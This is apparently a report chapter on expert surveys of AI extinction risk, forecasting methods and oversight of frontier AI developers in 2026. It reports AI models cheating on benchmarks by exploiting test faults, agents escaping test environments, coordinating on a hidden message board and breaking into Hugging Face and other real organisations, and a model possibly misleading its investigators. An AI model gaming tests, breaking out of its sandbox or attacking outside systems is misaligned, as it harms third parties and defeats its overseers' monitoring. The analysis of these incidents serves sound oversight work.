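Researchers have been asking experts how dangerous AI is since at least 2016, and the answers range from almost no danger to near-certain disaster. Most of the best-known questions are about human extinction, so a regulator couldn't use the answers as the probability that a model about to be released will help someone attack a power grid. The answers are more useful as evidence of how much qualified people disagree, and why.

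### A tournament that changed few minds

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months forecasting disasters and trying to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress how widely the answers varied. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

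The organisers offered participants money for persuading others but reported that few changed their minds, even among the most active. If participants had regarded one another as equally good judges, their views should have moved closer together, so presumably many did not. An AI expert might think that superforecasters don't understand the technology, while a superforecaster might think that AI experts have never had to learn how often confident predictions fail.

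*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the researchers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. For example, someone who thinks societies usually notice dangers in time will find a bad test result less alarming than someone who doubts this. A group this small, chosen for its disagreements, cannot show how common either view is. But the result gives regulators reason to doubt that more tests will bring the experts together, because part of the dispute is not about AI models.

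### How the question and the sample affect the answer

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a much larger set of answers, from researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey is the fourth in a series that began in 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in six such venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The answers were published in September 2026 but collected in December 2024, so the respondents had not seen any of the models in the June disputes.

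AI Impacts asked, without specifying a date, how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so the middle half of answers spans a 25-fold range.

The median had doubled from 5% in the 2023 survey, but opinion had shifted less than that. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People who are guessing tend to choose round numbers, and when many of them choose 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Grace (2022), who leads the surveys, suggested a similar explanation for an odd result in the 2022 survey. The median chance of disaster from humans failing to control AI was 10%, but the median for disaster from AI in general was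 5%, although the general question covers the narrower one. Different people had answered the two questions, and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

These figures are not comparable with the tournament's 3%, because permanent disempowerment is broader than extinction and the tournament question stopped at 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* instead defines a catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, has a much lower threshold. Its definition included events that cause a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years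 if people carried on as usual, and gave the other six more than 5%. Added together, those probabilities imply an expected total of at least two catastrophes by 2030, though one event might count under several risks. This forecast can be checked fairly soon, unlike a forecast of extinction.

Wording affects forecast dates just as much. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their estimate was 2098 when they were asked when machines could take over every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, yet the 56-year gap is about three times as large as the change in the first estimate since 2016. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the same gap appeared in earlier rounds.

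The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds a third definition. Its April and May 2026 panel defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their field on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median expert expected it in 2050. A minister could therefore truthfully give parliament 2042, 2050 or 2098 as the year in which experts expect human-level AI.

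The fourth survey had a response rate of 10%, so the people who didn't answer could have changed its results a great deal. About half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If nonrespondents were half as likely to do so, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an earlier round because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

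Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked, as one extreme case shows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a lightly adapted version of the extinction question, which its researchers put to an audience at Harvard before an event on AI risk. The respondents had chosen to attend, so they were not a representative sample of any wider group.

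Researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' sample because their employers publish less than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know something the academics don't, or may have absorbed their employers' expectations. This is difficult for regulators because the researchers with the best access to the newest models are also the hardest to survey.

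### The case against putting a number on extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities in policy partly because of the lack of comparable past events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, which forecasters call a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

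Astronomers have no case of an asteroid causing human extinction to study, but they can use physical theory and observations of thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones should occur. There is no comparable theory of how AI and the societies around it will develop. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent the technology, as saying in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

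A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory to base her forecast on might still ask people to trust her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by imagining two forecasters, F and G, who predict separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, G gives it 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

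Suppose a judge scores each forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. G's habit affects only one event in a hundred and puts her off by at most one percentage point, so F's average score is only about 0.000025 better, while luck makes individual scores vary by about 0.5. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, he would need on the order of a trillion.

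Their first figure may even be too low. The number required is roughly

2 × (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.000025)²,

where 1.645 is the standard multiplier for a 95% chance and the 2 allows for luck on both sides. This comes to about two billion.

But the example makes G's fault harder to detect than it needs to be, because F and G answer different questions and either may get luckier ones. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If those questions were all about events with a true chance below 1%, a little over a thousand would be enough. Collecting that many would be difficult but possible. Even then, someone who is good at predicting rare floods and coups may have no special skill at predicting extinction.

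Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. The logarithmic score also penalizes forecasters without limit for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so cautious forecasters will lean towards higher numbers. However, people who build AI for a living have reasons to think their work is safe, which puts downward pressure on their estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, but that optimism could make them either more hopeful or more frightened.

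A defender of forecasting can reply that officials who refuse to give a number still make a judgement. If an official calls a danger "negligible" and allows a launch, nobody can tell whether she meant one in a thousand or one in a billion, and it is hard to show later that she was wrong. Governments also have to plan for events that lack a good reference class, such as a war that turns nuclear.

Numerical forecasts can also help people find a nearer-term question on which they disagree. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%. Suppose also that the first sees a 1% chance that criminals using AI will black out a large city within three years, and the second sees an 80% chance. Such a blackout would favour the second expert's view of the world by 80 to one, while three years without one would favour the first's by about five to one. Forecasts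 like these would also be more relevant to the halt order than any estimate of the chance of extinction.

This reply defends forecasting convincingly, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose forecasting as an academic activity. It does less to justify basing a restriction on estimates of extinction risk, because stating a guess precisely does not add evidence for it.

### Measuring ignorance separately

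A single probability can mix what an expert knows with what she doesn't. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes separating the two. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, she might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But she has seen a star on only one of the six sides, so her "Belief" in a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. Only two sides definitely lack a star, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, represents her ignorance.

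Lohn proposes that experts on AI risk give three numbers that add up to 100%: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. An expert who says there is a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean 25%, 75% and no ignorance. She might also mean 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% ignorance, since a quarter of the little evidence she has points to catastrophe. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell which she means.

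Suppose two testers both say that a model has a one-in-50 chance of being dangerous. One has examined it thoroughly, and another month of testing would add little. The other has barely started, and the same month could change her estimate completely. A regulator that wants to justify a halt by the need for more evidence should therefore ask the testers how much they still don't know.

Lohn's approach is less helpful when confident experts contradict each other. In his example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses one man of murder and a witness who is 75% reliable accuses another. There is a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) that only the first is reliable, a 15% chance that only the second is, and a 5% chance that neither is. The remaining 60% would require both to be right, which is impossible. Dempster's rule, the standard one in this branch of mathematics, discards the 60% and scales up the rest,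 which gives 50% for the first man, 37.5% for the second and 12.5% for ignorance about who did it.

If the witnesses were two experts, one certain that a model is dangerous and the other certain that it is safe, a regulator using that rule would report only 12.5% ignorance, and the public would never learn that the experts had contradicted each other. The regulator should also publish the discarded 60%, which measures the conflict. Somebody still has to decide that one expert is 80% reliable and the other 75%, and that decision raises the same dispute about who counts as an expert.

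### How shorter forecasts have turned out

Experts have made some predictions about AI that can be checked within months, unlike forecasts of extinction by 2100, which nobody can check in time to use. Many of these short-term predictions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the survey as an attempt to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public.

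In the wave that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to both year-end forecasts.

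One benchmark result could be a fluke, but the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys have also moved their forecasts earlier, which suggests that progress surprised them too. In the 2022 survey, they gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by around 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and then to 2042.

A large panel does not protect against this kind of error, because averaging forecasts cancels individual mistakes that point in different directions but not a mistake that most of the panel shares. A regulator that had planned around the median expert's forecast of METR's measure would probably have been late.

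The fact that experts have underestimated AI capabilities does not show that they also underestimate the chance of catastrophe, which depends both on whether AI gains a dangerous capability and on whether disaster follows if it does. Suppose an expert puts the first at 20% and the second at 5%, for a total of 1%. If she raises the first figure to 60% because her past forecasts of capabilities were too slow, the total becomes 3%. Those forecasts are not evidence about the 5%, which could be far too high or far too low. Even a model that does well on software tasks may take years to change how people work, so experts who misjudged a benchmark may still be right about AI's effects.

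The superforecasters' answers suggest that much of the dispute is about the second figure. In the 2026 panel, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Yet superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction much less likely than the AI experts did. The two panels were four years apart and had different members, so the comparison is rough. Still, superforecasters don't seem to give lower estimates of extinction risk only because they expect AI to stay weak.

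### Who counts as an expert on extinction

Anyone who surveys experts must first decide whom to ask. AI Impacts surveys people who publish papers on AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, included 277 experts, of whom 97 were research staff at policy think tanks and only 63 were computer scientists. Both choices are defensible, but a regulator could cite whichever panel suited it without being dishonest.

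*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised the field of human extinction research as elitist, meaning that its members influence decisions but are unrepresentative of the population. Most of them worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires funded much of the research. The field's best-known writers also tended to share some unusual moral views, including that people should give enormous weight to the possible lives of technologically enhanced beings in the distant future.

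Those values can affect the estimates. The field's original definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Another billion years of peace and equality would still count as a catastrophe if there were no major technological progress. So a person who hears that "existential risk" is high may not realise that it covers some futures she would be happy with. Cremer and Kemp mention that journalists repeatedly reported the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. They add that his figure for AI relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers, so an official who heard similar numbers from Ord and from the survey might wrongly think that two independent sources agreed.

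The criticism applies less well to AI Impacts' respondents, who are mostly ordinary researchers with papers at large conferences. Half of them gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10%, so the worry extends beyond a small circle of philosophers and their donors. But it may not be researchers' main worry. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

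Cremer and Kemp want the field to be more diverse and want citizens' assemblies to consider its policy proposals. They cite work suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a uniform group of abler people. Diversity helps when people make different mistakes, but it cannot supply evidence that nobody has. The assemblies, like citizens' juries, are better suited to deciding which risks to accept. Cremer and Kemp also point to evidence that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, so assemblies would not necessarily lead to lighter regulation.

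A regulator can learn from surveys like these that the disagreement over AI is real and extends well beyond a few loud critics or company lobbyists. This weakens any official's claim that companies should obey because experts have settled the question. But if the true chance of disaster were 0.1%, the median researcher's estimate in the fourth AI Impacts survey would be wrong by a factor of 100, and a larger sample would only measure the same error more precisely.

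Experts who take the danger seriously also disagree about what to do. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, although 72% wanted more safety research. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the events of 2026, or the two surveys may have differed in their questions and respondents. Even a unanimous vote for a pause would only be advice, because nobody has given AI researchers the power to impose one.

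A regulator can still use the surveys to check whether its advisers reflect the range of views among researchers. If everyone it consults puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment above 25%, they all belong to the most worried quarter of published researchers, and if everyone puts it below 1%, they belong to the least worried. In either case, the companies and the public could reasonably ask why the regulator had not consulted researchers with other views.

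## What tests and incidents show about who understands frontier AI systems

Surveys record what researchers believe about AI in general, but the authority of an order to halt one model depends partly on who understands that model best. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, it depends on whether the developer would do better by following the regulator than by relying on its own judgment. In 2026, developers, independent evaluators and a government institute all examined the newest models, and their reports allow a rough comparison of how well each group understands them.

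### One model, three scores

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI limited to government-approved customers in June, shows how much a result can depend on the scoring. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one. From these results METR calculates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the same measure at an 80% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not the time a model can run by itself.

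Sol was hard to score because it often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting faults in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also published the results under two other scoring rules.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
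|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

An invented example helps explain why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model finishes 70% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks when cheating counts as failure. If its success rate keeps falling by 30 points each time the tasks get four times longer, it reaches 50% at about ten hours. Now suppose that counting the cheats as successes changes only the result for 16-hour tasks, raising it to 65%. The rate then falls by only five points for each fourfold increase, so the estimate grows about a hundredfold, to 1,000 hours, which is far longer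 than any task in the test.

If a law held back every model with a horizon above 40 hours, it would allow Sol's release under METR's usual scoring but delay it under either of the others. The right choice of scoring depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to limit the automation of research by AI, regulators should count cheating as failure, since a laboratory has no use for a faked result. They have some reason to count it as success if the law is meant to prevent cyberattacks, because finding and exploiting a fault in the test's software is close to the skill an attack requires.

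METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the level of self-improvement that OpenAI calls Critical. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. That is an informed judgement, but a regulator that cited it as a measurement would be claiming more than METR did.

Some tests also include tasks that nobody can complete as intended. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit flaws in software, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit by the required route. If the true figure is 35%, a model that solved every possible task without cheating would score 65%. Another model could get the same score by solving half of the possible tasks and cheating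 on enough of the rest, unless the scorer checked its methods. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the version OpenAI used did not check them.

### What OpenAI missed

In July 2026, during an ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. About 5% of the running model copies involved were GPT-5.6 Sol.

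OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about related activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal server. Security staff rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling that response did not know the board existed.

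Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI did not discover that its own models had carried out the attack until 20 July, four days after the announcement and one day after a security alert.

A developer may know its own model best, as people often say, but that knowledge helps little if it doesn't reach the people making decisions. At OpenAI, one team knew about the messages and another decided to restart the tests. OpenAI also had software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these evaluations. The company now says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though an incident is easier to detect after weeks of studying it.

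Outside evaluators did not anticipate the danger either. METR published its report on Sol on 26 June, the day before the alarm. It took some comfort from Sol's fairly open misbehaviour, because a company that could detect this would probably detect worse, and it saw OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring as a good sign. METR relied on what OpenAI had shared, but it did warn that conventional pre-release tests could not confirm that models were not learning to evade the monitoring. It also asked readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

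After the incident, OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, while OpenAI said a primary driver was the search for solutions online. The difference could matter for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little about agents that already had an answer and were trying to make it look legitimate.

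The inquiry also had serious limits. By agreement with OpenAI, it left out the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repair. The investigators could not query the main model. They started with about 285 transcripts and substantially revised their report on two return visits, receiving about 1,000 more transcripts on the second. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They reported that it made errors they did not catch for some time, and that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

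### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and within a day identified three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner company's test environment had left a connection open. Anthropic, the partner and the two victims that Anthropic could reach had all been unaware of the break-ins.

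The break-ins happened in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. An inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. An outsider therefore needs the complete records and software that can search them to find rare failures, and the software also makes mistakes. Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts. A fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August when staff were assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

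In a letter, US Representative Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth incident supports the complaint, because Anthropic found it while preparing for an outside inquiry.

Anthropic also misjudged what the incidents meant. In July it wrote that they were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew this claim after further experiments. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record and added clearer signs that the targets were real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. Its audits before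 release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

The US government's June directive covered two models, one of which was Mythos 5. But the government seems to have been worried about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, and even Anthropic did not yet know what Mythos 5 had done. The incident therefore does not vindicate the directive, and being right by accident gives companies no reason to trust a regulator's next decision.

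Anthropic disclosed another mistake in its August Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

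These cases are public largely because OpenAI and Anthropic published them, and a company that looked less carefully would appear to have a better record. Regulators and evaluators have also had far fewer chances to make such mistakes, since they don't run hundreds of thousands of tests. It would be unfair to conclude from the developers' errors that officials would have made fewer.

There is some evidence that a public body with access to frontier models can find problems for itself. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that this time the model had been given internet access deliberately. Official testers could therefore observe dangerous behaviour without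 waiting for the developer to disclose it. But the test also let a model act against outside systems, so it doesn't show that a government would run safer tests than a company. Anthropic has credited the institute and its American counterpart with having "materially improved" the security of its systems. A company has reasons to be polite to governments, but little to gain from admitting that outsiders found weaknesses it had missed.

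### How a supervisor can know less and still help

A regulator that relies on published reports learns what companies have noticed and chosen to disclose, often months later. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes to narrow this gap through supervision, which would give officials the power to gather information and considerable discretion over how to use it. Bank examiners, for example, can read a bank's internal records and question its staff without first showing that it broke a rule.

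Wills thinks governments should use supervision only when no other form of regulation would achieve the goal, the goal is important enough to outweigh the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work. He argues that frontier AI meets these conditions. The incidents give some support to the claim that supervision could work, because Anthropic needed only a day to find three break-ins once it had a reason to look. A supervisor who had heard about OpenAI's alarm on 27 June could have asked every other developer whether its test environments were cut off from the internet, without needing to understand Claude better than Anthropic did.

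But she would have needed to hear about the alarm, and OpenAI's own staff had not thought it serious enough to stop the evaluation. A duty to report serious incidents would not have helped if nobody at the company recognised one. This is an argument for letting supervisors see raw security alerts and talk to the people who handle them, although supervisors would then have to deal with a great many false alarms.

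Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *From Principles to Rules*, which compares specific rules with broad principles. A specific rule might list the network settings that every test environment must have. Such a rule is easy to enforce but can quickly become outdated. A principle might require only that developers test models securely, which leaves room for better methods but leaves companies less sure what the regulator will accept. They recommend starting mostly with principles and having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them.

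Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on several assumptions. These include that developers are best placed to devise safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators, despite limited expertise, can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The assumption about regulators seems right for the 2026 incidents. Few officials could have written a rule in advance that covered everything the agents did, but many could have asked whether the monitoring software was switched on. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong, and they want governments to build up regulators' expertise urgently.

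### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo, which tests models for developers, wants companies to give evaluators the same access employees have. It has a stake in this proposal because it hopes to do the work itself, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

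Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access in September, but the dispute soon shifted to what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have office space, company computers and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

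Five days later, a METR review appeared that dated from before the new terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. Even so, reviewers who see only a company's report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it gives, but not whether it left anything out.

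METR had already begun a much deeper study, separate from the embedding programme, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes about 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The models behind the acceleration included several that Anthropic had not released, so people without inside access could not have measured it properly.

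The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, capable evaluators with years of experience misjudged the pace until they saw the internal data, and a regulator without that data would probably have done no better.

The public still cannot check most of the reasoning. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, although they could state their overall conclusions about risk freely. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially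 sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from rivals, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a public supervisor who is bound to secrecy.

The study also produced the kind of disagreement a regulator might have to settle. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A company that sets its own threshold and decides whether its models have reached it is judging itself. METR had no model launch at stake, but it published its view on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed.

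OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, followed on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised. Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI had dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

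A company that invites an evaluator in can also withdraw its access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it uses access and computing credits that the companies provide. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI alone used an estimated $400,000 of credits. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A regulator could help with all of these problems by requiring access that companies cannot withdraw.

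### Which questions each of them judges better

Developers have the best claim to judge how a model works, why training produced a particular behaviour and how to correct it. Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 needed people who knew its training, and no regulator is likely to match them soon. A developer has a much weaker claim to judge whether its own safeguards are working. OpenAI and Anthropic each believed that their test environments kept models away from the internet, and each was wrong for weeks or months. Checking such a belief requires access and persistence more than rare scientific talent.

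Independent evaluators with full access are probably the best judges of whether a company's safety claims follow from its evidence and whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they know the science and gain nothing from a launch. Their judgement deserves less weight when the company has chosen the questions or the data, and they are often too slow for a decision due within a week. The Decoder reports that the evaluator METR thinks a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months.

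A public supervisor has the advantage of seeing across companies. Rivals will not show one another their security alerts, but each could show them to the same supervisor, who could then warn the others. The supervisor also has a better claim than an invited evaluator to decide when a company must answer a question, because the supervisor acts under the law and cannot be dismissed by the company. Neither the company, the evaluator nor the supervisor can settle by testing how much danger the public should accept.

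The normal justification thesis therefore supports orders to open records, keep monitors running and submit to outside checks more strongly than an order based on a regulator's own view that a model is dangerous. The halt order in the opening example falls between the two, since it makes the company wait for outside testers. But testers who see only the finished model may miss problems that arise during training or in other models. OpenAI's trouble, for example, began during training in May, among models it had no plans to launch.

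## What experiments and polls show about public trust in uncertain regulators

Officials who halt a model before outside testers have examined it must also decide how much doubt to admit. If they say the chance of disaster is anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 50, people may think they are incompetent, but if they sound certain, test results may soon contradict them. Psychologists have studied both risks, though mostly with official statistics and vaccines, not AI. Their studies measure trust, which is one part of perceived legitimacy.

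### Admitting uncertainty about a number

Many scientists and journalists assume that admitting uncertainty reduces trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third saw the figure with a statement that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

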